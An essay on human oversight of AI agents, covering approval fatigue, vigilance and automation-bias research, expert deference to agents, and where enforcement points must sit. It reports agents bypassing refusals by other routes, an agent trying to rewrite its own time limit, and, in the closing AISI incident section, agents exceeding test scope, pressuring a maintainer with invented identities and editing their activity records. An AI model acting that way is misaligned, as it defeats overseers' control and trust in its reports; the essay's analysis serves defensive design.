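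Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. The survey's sample wasn't representative and its results can't show cause, but they don't support the idea that warning people about risks will make them read the prompts.

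Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without checking them closely.

### Neglect or a better way of supervising?

Someone who stops reading prompts may still be supervising the agent by interrupting it when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) makes this case from a study of millions of interactions. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work from the user's instruction until it stops.

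Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and interrupt when something goes wrong. The company concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

Other studies lend this some support. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed its work afterwards. Someone who does all of this is still overseeing the agent even if they skip approval prompts. If people catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands through prompts, they lose little protection by giving them up.

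The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it seems, however. Experienced users still let more than 90% of turns run without stepping in, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Turns also vary in length. In Anthropic's later analysis, an instruction from a novice led to about 5 actions and one from an expert to about 12. If new and experienced users differ in the same way, new users who interrupt 5% of turns step in about once per 100 actions, while experienced users who interrupt 9% step in about 0.75 times per 100. This is only an illustration, because expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with the product, but it shows that interruptions per turn can rise while interruptions per action fall.

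The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. The next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but none of the five common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about stopping a dangerous action. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in when the agent has misunderstood the task, but only 34% said they do so when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Most interruptions seem to be about getting the work done properly, so they don't show that anyone would notice the payroll folder.

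Anthropic offers other explanations for the pattern. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the product's default settings pushed newcomers towards approving each step. Software is also unusually easy to supervise from a distance, because people can test it before releasing it. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start.

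Wu and colleagues did not find that developers who gave agents more freedom checked the remaining requests more closely or used more safeguards. In 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type that they tested, these developers also let more actions through without a close look, and none of 110 comparisons linked greater freedom to greater use of safeguards. These results suggest that experienced users are not replacing approval prompts with something better.

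Watching an agent and interrupting it is probably better than approving its actions when people can see and undo the mistakes, because it puts their attention where they use it best. It is hard to defend as a replacement for approval when the action is a permanent deletion. Approval gives little protection if a user approves automatically, but she can't interrupt a deletion within two seconds either, so something else has to block the command. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its public API are irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 20 tool calls a minute would still take an irreversible action about every six minutes.

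### Do people do better when they take their time?

Although its experiment showed that people review an agent's actions badly, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment tested only people clicking through prompts in the middle of other work, and someone who sets out to check one important change may do much better.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the first. Each of 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a fault that the tests missed. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that code could pass the tests and still be wrong.

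Even with time and tools to investigate, they found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39%. This figure isn't comparable with 13.6%, because a subtle error in a program differs from a dangerous command. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers to say when a task is beyond them. Better displays may not fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but barely improved their accuracy.

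Better programmers fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a reviewer who has used agents for years may be no better at fixing such faults than a newcomer who knows the subject.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a task with a hidden fault came straight after one with failed tests, participants fixed the fault in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. These groups are small and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. In ordinary use, there are usually many harmless actions between visible failures.

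Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time went on the repair. Even so, at 10.8 minutes each, a reviewer finishes five or six tasks an hour, while the eight agents in the storage example send her 192 requests in the same hour.

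## What does an overseer need in order to notice and act?

Even with 10.8 minutes for every request, a reviewer could look directly at a problem and miss it. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who monitor machines, and their work points to four causes of failure: attention declines during a long watch, people overlook what they rarely see, they trust a machine that is usually right, and they lose skills they no longer practice because the machine does the work. Noticing a problem is also useless if the overseer lacks the authority to act, and that authority depends more on her employer than on her.

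### Why capable people miss things

During the Second World War, British radar operators on submarine patrol seemed to miss more signals as a watch went on. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948) reproduced the problem with a blank dial whose pointer moved one small step every second. Watchers had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped two steps at once, which happened twelve times each half-hour at irregular intervals. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three, even though the jumps stayed just as easy to see.

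Watching a dashboard for hours while it shows no problems is much like this. Clicking through approval prompts keeps people busier, so the catch rate of Anthropic's testers may have fallen over a session for a different reason.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a long wait. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything give up the search sooner. If 2 in 1,000 agent requests are dangerous, they are a fifth as common as the tools were at the lowest rate in that experiment.

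Some of these misses may happen because people respond too quickly and press the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back their last answer, and most of the increase in misses for rare targets disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then found that the increase persisted with harder images. This suggests that delaying an agent's action for a few seconds after a reviewer clicks "allow" would help if the reviewer immediately regrets the click, but not if they never saw the folder name.

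Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students performed a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that flagged events and recommended actions. When the aid failed to flag an event that the gauges plainly showed, students who had the aid missed it about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time. Professionals also make these errors. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites simulator studies in which airline pilots had error rates of around 55% even though the information they needed was in front of them.

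In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automation bias and concluded that it affects both experts and novices, and both individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. They attribute it largely to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks stop watching the ones the machine seems to be handling, and an agent's user nearly always has other tasks.

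Bainbridge (1983) argues for a fourth cause in *Ironies of Automation*, but does not test it experimentally. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, including taking over when something unusual happens. Taking over needs more skill than routine operation, but the operator no longer gets the routine practice that built the skill.

Some of the best recent evidence is medical. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system to point out growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compares two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may also have changed, but a fall that large within months is worrying.

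Some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and took away the automation. The pilots still flew well by hand, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of where they were, deciding what came next, and noticing that an instrument had failed. Similarly, the reviewer of the storage account will always be able to click "refuse", but if she hasn't tidied the account herself for a year, she no longer knows which programs read which folders.

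### What changes when the machine is an agent

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents combine all these problems, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user who has too much to read, most of it harmless, falls back on shortcuts such as assuming that a fluent plan is sound. The more work she delegates, the less she practises the judgement that oversight requires.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer approves a confident, easily skimmed plan. If the developer counts approvals as successes when training the next model, that model will produce more plans of this kind, which get even less scrutiny, even if nobody intends this. Much of their evidence on declining skills comes from other forms of automation and from chatbots, so how fast agents erode judgement is an open question.

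Passi and Singh think a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and failures stand out less. The experiment by Wolfe and colleagues suggests that automated checks also make oversight harder. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous, and a check blocks 89% of those while letting all the harmless ones through. The company is much safer, but a reviewer placed behind the check now sees a dangerous command about once in 900 instead of once in 100, and becomes worse at spotting them.

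People may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise as they unfold. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt, and some evidently do scrutinise an agent's work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on the same data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some completeness to break the task down and check what the agent had done.

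### A trial in which a coin flip chose the agent's opinion

Experts who use agents usually believe they still make the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this belief in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code. Their client, a fictional farming cooperative, had to decide whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or close it.

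The analysis involved five choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in level | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | Those enrolled in the service | The full membership |
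| How to weight them | Each farm equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the participant's agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent's hidden instructions forbade it to falsify data and told it to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. No participant suspected that anyone had set the agent's view in advance.

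On the four analytical choices, participants went with the agent 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The trial's main measure is

*effect of the agent's leaning = P(person picks A when the agent favours A) − P(person picks A when the agent favours B)*

which comes to roughly 86% − 14%, or 72 percentage points. If nobody picked an option just to contradict the agent, the coin settled about 72% of these choices, and participants would have made the other 28% the same way whatever the agent favoured.

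Both options were defensible every time, so the trial measures deference rather than error. An analyst with no strong view on weighting does nothing wrong by taking a competent agent's suggestion, and this agent seems to have been competent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it, with median times of 90 and 65 minutes respectively. If the two groups were comparable, refusing the agent's help to stay independent would have done more harm than good.

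The deference still matters because people didn't notice it. When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An employer who saw an expert's signature on such a report would reasonably think it reflected two judgements, the agent's and the expert's.

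The effect on the recommendation itself was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned leanings were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This suggests that someone who steers the intermediate choices can largely steer the conclusion without arguing for it.

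IT之家 reports that neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence on participants. However, the participants knew their methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of analytical experience. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, and the agent had instructions to take a side. KIberblick notes that even without an assigned leaning, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many companies used that agent, they could mistake its repeated choices for agreement among many experts.

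In the storage account, whether "old" means one year or two is a choice of this kind. The administrator will probably accept whichever the agent proposes, and a reviewer looking for mistakes won't find one. Deleting the payroll folder is different because it is a mistake.

### Do people correct a system that is wrong?

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options in an everyday decision, such as choosing a fitness tracker, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden objective of promoting an inferior option, and they moved preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87% of participants called one kind of misaligned adviser helpful, and 79% said the same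 of the other. The participants were consumers chatting with an adviser, not professionals supervising an agent, but their approval was no sign that the advice had served them well.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a system that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair. The overseers were equally likely to follow both, so their presence did not prevent the discrimination.

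Decisions were less biased by gender with the fair system, but participants' own prejudices still affected them. When participants overrode a recommendation, they might be correcting the machine's bias or adding their own. The difference in the formula for an overseer's effect can therefore be zero or even negative, even if she intervenes often. A company that counts overrides as proof of oversight would miss this lack of benefit.

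As with the professor's refused meetings, discrimination is also hard to see in one application at a time.

### Judging before seeing the machine's view

If the first opinion given sways people towards it, one remedy is for the overseer to record her own view before the agent's recommendation appears, which Mitchell and colleagues call pre-commitment. Participants in the coin-flip trial seldom did this unprompted. On 77% of the analytical choices, the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one.

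It also shows that having an opinion is not enough. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. This was 53 percentage points higher than when the agent agreed, which implies a rate of about 7% in that case. Participants may have held those opinions weakly, and writing one down with a reason might make it harder to change, but the trial didn't test that.

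In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with help from an AI. Those who had to enter a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, and the extra step didn't lengthen the task. But they were less likely to agree whether the AI was right or wrong, so the step made them more independent without necessarily making them more accurate. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

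People also dislike the extra effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several designs that force people to think before they accept an AI's answer. The designs reduced overreliance, but participants gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. A company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction would therefore reject the most effective designs.

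Nobody can form an independent view of 192 requests an hour. The reviewer could form one once per run if she listed the folders that must be kept before seeing which ones the agent wants to delete. Any folder on both lists would then need an explanation. She would catch "export_old" this way only if she knows about payroll, so the method depends on the knowledge Bainbridge expected her to lose.

### Evidence that does not come from the agent

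An approval prompt that reads "delete export_old (unused since last year)" gives the reviewer the agent's conclusion. If the screen also included storage service records showing that the payroll program had opened the folder three days ago, she could see the conflict without knowing anything about payroll. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking an agent's summaries against the raw logs because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did and why.

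More explanation from the agent is a poor substitute for independent evidence. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Making independent evidence available isn't enough, because the students in the flight experiment had working gauges and followed the aid anyway. The evidence has to appear next to the decision, ideally only when it contradicts the agent, or overseers will ignore it. Someone also has to build and maintain the link between the two systems.

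An overseer may need to see what the agent could have done instead. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, showed 48 novice analysts the results of data analyses and asked for their estimates before and after. Each participant saw one extreme result in one task and a set of alternatives in another. The study measured how far people moved towards an extreme result:

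*weight of advice = (estimate afterwards − estimate before) / (displayed result − estimate before)*

Someone who expects an effect of 10, sees a result of 30 and revises their estimate to 24 has moved 14 of the 20 points toward the result, a weight of 0.7. Displaying the alternatives lowered the weight by about 0.28 on average, which would leave the same person at about 18. People rarely thought of alternatives on their own. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific one.

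When participants saw alternatives, they spent about 138 seconds longer and found the task more demanding. That is little extra time for a decision about a farming programme, but adding it to every request from eight agents would create more than seven hours of extra work each hour. Nine alternatives brought little benefit over three, so a short list may be enough. However, experts prepared the alternatives in this study, and an agent asked to list its own might leave out the one that matters.

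### Fewer and larger decisions

The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often. If a filter removes mostly safe requests, dangerous ones also become a larger share of what the reviewer reads, which makes her less likely to miss them. Suppose 1,000 requests include 10 dangerous ones, and she misses them at the same rates as Wolfe's participants. If she reads everything, the danger rate is 1% and she catches 7. If a filter sends her 90 requests, including 9 of the dangerous ones, the rate rises to 10% and she catches 84% of the 9, or between 7 and 8, with less than a tenth of the reading. If the filter loses two of the dangerous requests and sends her 80 in all, she catches fewer than 7. On these figures, the filter has to keep more than 83% of the dangerous requests for her to catch more than she would by reading everything. Wolfe's participants were checking X-rays rather than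 commands, so the exact threshold means little, but a filter can still lose more dangerous requests than the reviewer's improved detection makes up for.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee that people read them more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts and blocked the least overreach, while those asked to approve each action saw 18.0. The rules didn't reliably save time either, counting the time spent writing them. The arrangements differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show whether fewer prompts made people less careful.

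The content of prompts may matter more than their number. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. An agent might copy a customer list into a shared folder and, an hour later, give an outside partner access to that folder. Each step looks harmless on its own. Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and the reviewer sees all its changes together. The reviewer would then see that the folder opened to the partner contains the customer list.

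A careless approval also does more damage when the decision is larger, since one click might release 300 deletions instead of one. A batch can only wait for review if the agent works on a copy or holds back its irreversible steps until the end.

### Rotation and practice

Rest is the oldest remedy for declining attention with evidence behind it. When Mackworth's watchers alternated half an hour at the clock with half an hour off, their detection stayed near its first half-hour level. Watching agents on this schedule requires two people for every post, or other work in between. Rotation is harder in office work than it was at the clock, where anyone could take over watching the pointer. Whoever takes over the storage account has to learn what the agent has done so far and which folders matter, and in the first few minutes she may approve something that her predecessor would have questioned.

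Practice can help people notice rare errors. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of searching in which targets were common, with feedback on every answer, reduced misses when people went back to searching for rare targets. Mitchell and colleagues propose similarly planting known errors in an agent's output and responding to misses with a break, a rotation or retraining. They warn that monitoring reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, that managers could later use the results against reviewers, and that people may start working for any score used as a target.

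Mitchell and colleagues and the World Economic Forum article both recommend that overseers regularly work without the system to maintain their underlying skills, as pilots do by flying without the autopilot. The article gives the example of a lawyer who has reviewed AI-drafted contracts for two years and may have become worse at noticing what a draft leaves out. Unaided work takes longer and may be of lower quality. The evidence for requiring it comes mostly from studies showing that skills decline. Nobody yet knows how many hours of practice would keep an overseer of agents competent.

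Training about bias is cheaper and probably weaker, given what Parasuraman and Manzey found, but the kind of training matters. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some trainees experience an aid's failures and only told others that failures could happen. Those who had experienced failures checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. The reviewer may therefore learn more from an afternoon in a copy of the storage account, with an agent that deletes the wrong things, than from a slide on automation bias.

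### The authority to stop

An overseer who notices a problem still has to decide that stopping is worth it to her. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *p* that a request is harmful. Letting it through risks blame for the harm, and stopping it risks irritation over a needless delay. If she weighs only the consequences for herself, she stops the agent when

*p > cost to her of a needless stop / (cost to her of a needless stop + cost to her of a missed harm)*

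If a missed harm would be ten times as bad for the overseer as a needless stop, she will stop a request only when the chance of harm is above 1/11, or about 9%. For the company, losing a payroll folder may be a thousand times as bad as delaying a clean-up, so it would want her to stop the request when the chance is above roughly 0.1%. She therefore lets through a request with a 2% chance of disaster, and a better screen would not change that, because she has already read the request, understood it and judged the odds correctly.

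The right to halt work without penalty reduces what an overseer personally loses by stopping it. This right has to cover stops that turn out to be unnecessary, because at a threshold of 0.1% nearly all of them will. But if needless stops had no downside for her, the formula would imply that she should stop everything. A sensible employer therefore protects every stop made in good faith but still tracks the false alarm rate and, if it is high, looks for a fault in the arrangement before blaming her.

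Fear of blame also hides problems. Edmondson (1996) compared drug errors in eight hospital units and found more recorded errors in the better-led ones, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. Similarly, if a company's reviewers rarely stop its AI agents, the agents may be safe, or the reviewers may be afraid to stop them.

Mitchell and colleagues would remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and keep the oversight role away from anyone who benefits from an approval. That separation is hard to arrange for agents, because the overseer is usually the person who wants the task done. A second reviewer with no stake in the task solves the problem but requires another salary, so it makes most sense for the few actions that nobody can undo. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants said they put their company's interests before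 fairness, and the interviews showed a need for guidance on when to override the system.

Passi and Singh think an employer owes an overseer several things, some of which the law now also requires. Time is the easiest of these to check. If an employer assigns a reviewer eight agents and allows her 15 seconds per request, she can't use her authority on any request that takes longer than that to understand.

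### The test car in Tempe

When an organisation makes a person responsible for an automated system but gives her little control over it, she becomes what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a moral crumple zone. She takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the system and its makers, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Passi and Singh expect the users of AI agents to end up in this position.

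On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The safety operator behind the wheel had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at that point, to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms, so the warning reached the operator 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's software was driving. A few months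 earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The warning came too late for the operator to respond. She would have had time only if she had already been watching the road, and Uber had designed a job in which people could be expected to stop watching, based on Mackworth's experiment. The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the immediate cause. It found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency contributed to the crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

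The Tempe crash fits Elish's term only partly. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen it, so the operator did have some control, and watching television at the wheel isn't the same as a lapse of attention in the second hour of a dull shift. She can be at fault without making Uber less so. Punishing her did not fix the one-second pause, the disabled brakes or the empty second seat, any of which would have endangered the next pedestrian too.

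### Does being responsible make people careful?

Someone could reply that naming a responsible person is useful because it makes that person uncomfortable. An operator who knows she will answer for a death has a reason to put the phone away, while people who all share the blame may not feel it. In the formula for stopping, a higher personal penalty for missed harm lowers the threshold at which she acts.

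Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, told participants in a simulated flight task that they would have to justify their performance. Those who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer of the automated aid's wrong recommendations. Such accountability is one of the few measures that have reduced automation bias in an experiment, and it takes almost no effort to introduce.

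But those participants had accurate gauges and time to read them, so it was enough that accountability made them look. A reviewer whose screen shows "removing old files, step 3 of 5" will learn nothing about payroll from it, however much she fears blame. Naming her as accountable is therefore fair, and likely to help, once her employer has given her the information, the time and the protected right to stop the agent. If the employer names her first, she may refuse every doubtful request to protect herself, or approve them all and hope nothing goes wrong.

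## Where in the system must a person be able to intervene?

A reviewer can have good information, enough time and the right to stop an agent, but lack an intervention point, which is a place in the system where a person's decision can still change what the agent does. An intervention point needs an enforcement point, a component outside the model that can block an action regardless of the model's output. The first reviewer of the storage account had a pause button, but it stopped only the model. A bulk deletion job kept running inside the storage service because the button wasn't connected to anything that could block it.

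### From the goal to the missing files

An action passes through several places before it has an effect. In the table, the gateway is a server that requests go through to reach outside services. The credentials are the keys the storage service uses to check that a request comes from an authorized sender.

| Place | What a person can see there | What she can stop | What it costs to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
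| Goal | "Clean up old files", but no file names | The whole run | A few minutes before the agent starts |
| Plan | The rule "unchanged for a year" and perhaps a list of folders | A bad rule, before any command exists | One delay per run |
| Tool call | One command | That command, if something holds it | One delay per command |
| Harness | The command, the run so far and the agent's permissions | Anything the agent does through its tools, but not a job already running elsewhere | One delay per command held |
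| Gateway | Requests from every agent and script, without the reasons for them | Any request that crosses it | Delays for every agent that shares it, and some requests that time out |
| Credentials | What each key allows | Everything a key allows, by withdrawing it | Nothing if she limits the key beforehand, otherwise all work that uses it |
| Receiving system | The files, and which programs opened them and when | Any deletion, whoever asks for it | Delays for staff as well as agents |
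| Effect | An empty folder and, later, a failed payroll | Nothing | Too late to wait |

When an AI agent plans to clean up stored files, the administrator who reads the plan knows the purpose of the clean-up, but the storage service has the records of which programs use each folder. Someone has to combine this information, either by showing the administrator the records next to the plan or by having the service hold any deletion of a recently used folder for review.

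Checks at later points also cover more. A check in the harness covers one agent, one at the gateway covers every agent and script, and one in the storage service also covers staff and intruders. But the further a check is from the goal, the less it can take into account which deletions make sense.

People can easily overlook some of the systems and people an agent's action affects. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) advises companies that build agents to start by listing everything the agent can do to the outside world, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the clean-up, that list would include the payroll program and everyone it pays, though neither appears in the administrator's request.

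### Four rules for placing a point

Computer security has dealt with a version of this problem for more than fifty years. In 1972, James Anderson's planning study for the US Air Force described a "reference monitor", a component that checks a program's attempts to access data. It had to check every attempt, resist tampering and be small enough to test thoroughly. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper on protecting information in computers included the first requirement among its design principles as "complete mediation", which means that the system must check every access to every object.

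Both ideas suit agents because neither relies on the program behaving well. But a reference monitor needs only a fraction of a second to check whether an action is allowed, and a person needs much longer to judge whether the program should take it. Human approval therefore needs two further rules about time.

One requirement is that a person can intervene before an action's effect becomes irreversible. If a storage service has a recycle bin, a deletion command only moves files there, and anyone can restore them until the service empties the bin. Without a bin, the loss is final when the command runs. The same command may therefore need approval in one account and not in another. Shi and DiFranzo describe a similar problem in programming, where people often review an agent's work when it proposes to merge a finished change into the shared code. That review is early enough if merging is the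 step that matters, but too late if the agent's tests have already contacted an outside service or a command has exposed a password.

Now suppose the harness holds every use of the agent's delete tool. The agent could still remove the files with a Python script, overwrite them with empty ones, or change a retention setting so that the storage service deletes them overnight. This doesn't take any ill intent, since an agent that meets a refusal may simply try another way to finish its task. *Every route to the effect must pass through the point.*

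Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose routing all access covered by a policy, whether to tools, data, other agents or outside services, through a layer called an agent mesh. The mesh can allow a request, block it, change it (by removing personal data, for example) or pause it for a person. The simplest way to prevent an agent from bypassing the mesh is to withhold credentials from the agent. If only the mesh's gateway holds the credentials for a storage service, the service will reject requests from a script that bypasses the gateway.

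Intervening is harder when an agent works through a web browser. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a user who signs an agent in to one application may open others through the same login. They would have the agent ask for approval just before a submission that is hard to reverse, since asking before every click would defeat the purpose of delegating. The person should then see the proposed change, the records it affects and what remains uncertain, because a screenshot may not show what the button will do. A company rarely controls the website, so it can usually control only the harness, its own network and the account it lets the agent use.

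Many companies start with an instruction such as "never delete payroll files". The model receives it as text, along with the user's request and everything the agent has read. The model will usually comply, but nothing in the system forces it to, so *something outside the model must enforce the decision*. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) accordingly treats constraints and control points as part of the harness. Even that is not enough if the agent can edit the harness's settings and switch off its own approval prompts. This is a practical concern, since Sakana AI's research agent tried to rewrite its own time limit.

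Luo and Leon-Garcia apply the same rule to an agent that coordinates other agents. The coordinating agent may request more permissions, but a separate reference monitor checks each request against the limits people have set, and only people can change those limits. They still want agents to have good instructions, since an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions wastes time even if the mesh blocks them all.

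The action carried out must be the action the reviewer approved, even if something changes between approval and execution. A reviewer may approve the deletion of a folder called "temp", and a colleague may save a contract there before the command runs. Or the reviewer may approve a clean-up script that the agent edits before running it. The harness can ensure that the action matches the approval by storing the exact command and the list of files it will affect, running only the stored copy, and asking for approval again if anything has changed. Each approval should also expire and work only once.

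The display also has to show the reviewer what will run. Anthropic's testers saw a dangerous command when a harmless one would run, and a faulty display could also show a harmless command when a dangerous one would run.

Following all four rules doesn't guarantee that anyone makes a real decision. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran a prototype of their design 50 times on each of three test applications. They had a script approve every request for human review so that the runs could finish unattended. The prototype showed that a checkpoint can intercept an action, but no person decided whether the action should go ahead.

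### A stranger as the last safeguard

In July 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations during a cyber security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of that model's 43 runs were affected.

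In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the agents caused real harm.

The maintainer's review satisfied the placement rules for that change because it came before the change could reach users, no contribution could enter the project without it, and the agent couldn't accept its own work. But agents also sent messages and files directly to people, which the maintainer couldn't stop. When someone questioned the change, the agent edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless, so a reviewer also needs records that the agent cannot alter.

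AISI had no comparable intervention point of its own. The agents acted between 25 and 28 July, and the institute noticed on the morning of the 28th, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It ended all the runs within an hour of that alert, but up to three days after the first of these actions. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

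AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed. A gateway could have allowed those downloads while holding any request to send a message, create an account or publish something. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run.

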